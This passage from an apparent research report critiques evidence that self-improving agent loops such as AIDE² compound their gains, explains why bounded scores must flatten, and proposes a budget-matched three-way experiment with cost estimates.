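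In neither the main text nor the appendices do Srikanth and colleagues compare the result with 99 independent rewrites of the first agent. The run itself contains almost no such rewrites, because the system accepted the second one and every later rewrite built on an improved agent. A capable model might well have fixed the ever-growing prompts in a single rewrite, but the final agent combines several changes, and one rewrite would be less likely to find them all.

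Srikanth and colleagues tested compounding separately, in the ignition test described at the start of the report. The evolved agent came from step 47, and both it and the human-built agent began by rewriting that version. They ended almost level, at 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40. This might mean that the evolved agent improves agents faster, but the researchers consider three runs per agent too few to tell.

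The ignition test is also demanding, because to pass it the evolved agent must be better at improving other agents than an expert-built agent is. Testing whether the loop raised this ability at all would require comparing the evolved agent with the first agent in the same role. If the first agent ran the loop badly, an evolved agent that matched the expert-built one would have become better at improving agents, even though nothing accelerated.

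### Why slowing gains settle little

The improvements in AIDE² became less frequent as the run went on, and the gains of other loops also tend to flatten. It is tempting to take this as evidence against compounding. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, explain why any score with a maximum must behave this way. If an agent starts at V₀ on a scale that ends at 1, and round t adds η_t, then all the gains together satisfy

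η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

An agent that starts at 0.5 on a benchmark with a maximum score of 1 can gain 0.05 at most ten times. If the rounds continue, its gains must shrink toward zero, even if it keeps getting better at improving itself. For the same reason, its score can't accelerate for long.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also suggest that rewriting the scaffold can widen the range of changes an agent can make, but that the unchanged model sets an ultimate limit. They propose testing this by holding the model fixed and adding scaffold capabilities one at a time, but they haven't run the experiment. In their data on real programming sessions, changes to the code diminish from commit to commit, but the same happened among programmers before AI tools existed, so the decline alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

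A better measure of improving ability is how much it costs to improve the same starting agent by a given amount. If later rewriters need less money to raise that agent's score from 20% to 30%, they have become better improvers, regardless of their own scores.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would compare three methods using the same model, starting agent and evaluator. The first would make independent rewrites of the starting agent. The second would let changes accumulate but keep the rewriter fixed. In the third, each accepted agent would take over the rewriting. All three would have the same total budget in dollars, including failed rewrites and evaluation. The second and third would also use the same rule for choosing which agent to rewrite. The experimenters would then score the best agent from each method on new tasks.

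If independent rewrites kept up with the other two methods, the loop would be an expensive form of sampling.

Even a clear win for the third method might reflect a single early jump in rewriting ability. The experimenters should therefore save the rewriters from several points in its runs and give each the same fresh agent, an unfamiliar kind of task and the same budget in dollars. *Hyperagents* runs a similar test but sets the budget in rewrites. If improvements compound, the cost of a given improvement would fall steadily from the earliest rewriter to the latest. The original agent and a good human-built one should take the same test, to show whether the later rewriters beat only a weak starting point or also an expert's work.

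The three-way comparison need not be expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks costs about $5, so testing the 80 agents in a run would cost about $400. Twenty runs of each method would cost about $24,000, plus the calls that write the changes. Their one full run on SWE-bench cost roughly the same. If scores vary between runs as much as theirs did, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, twenty runs of each method would be enough to detect a difference of about two points, well below the ten-point gap they found on Polyglot between the full system and a fixed rewriter.
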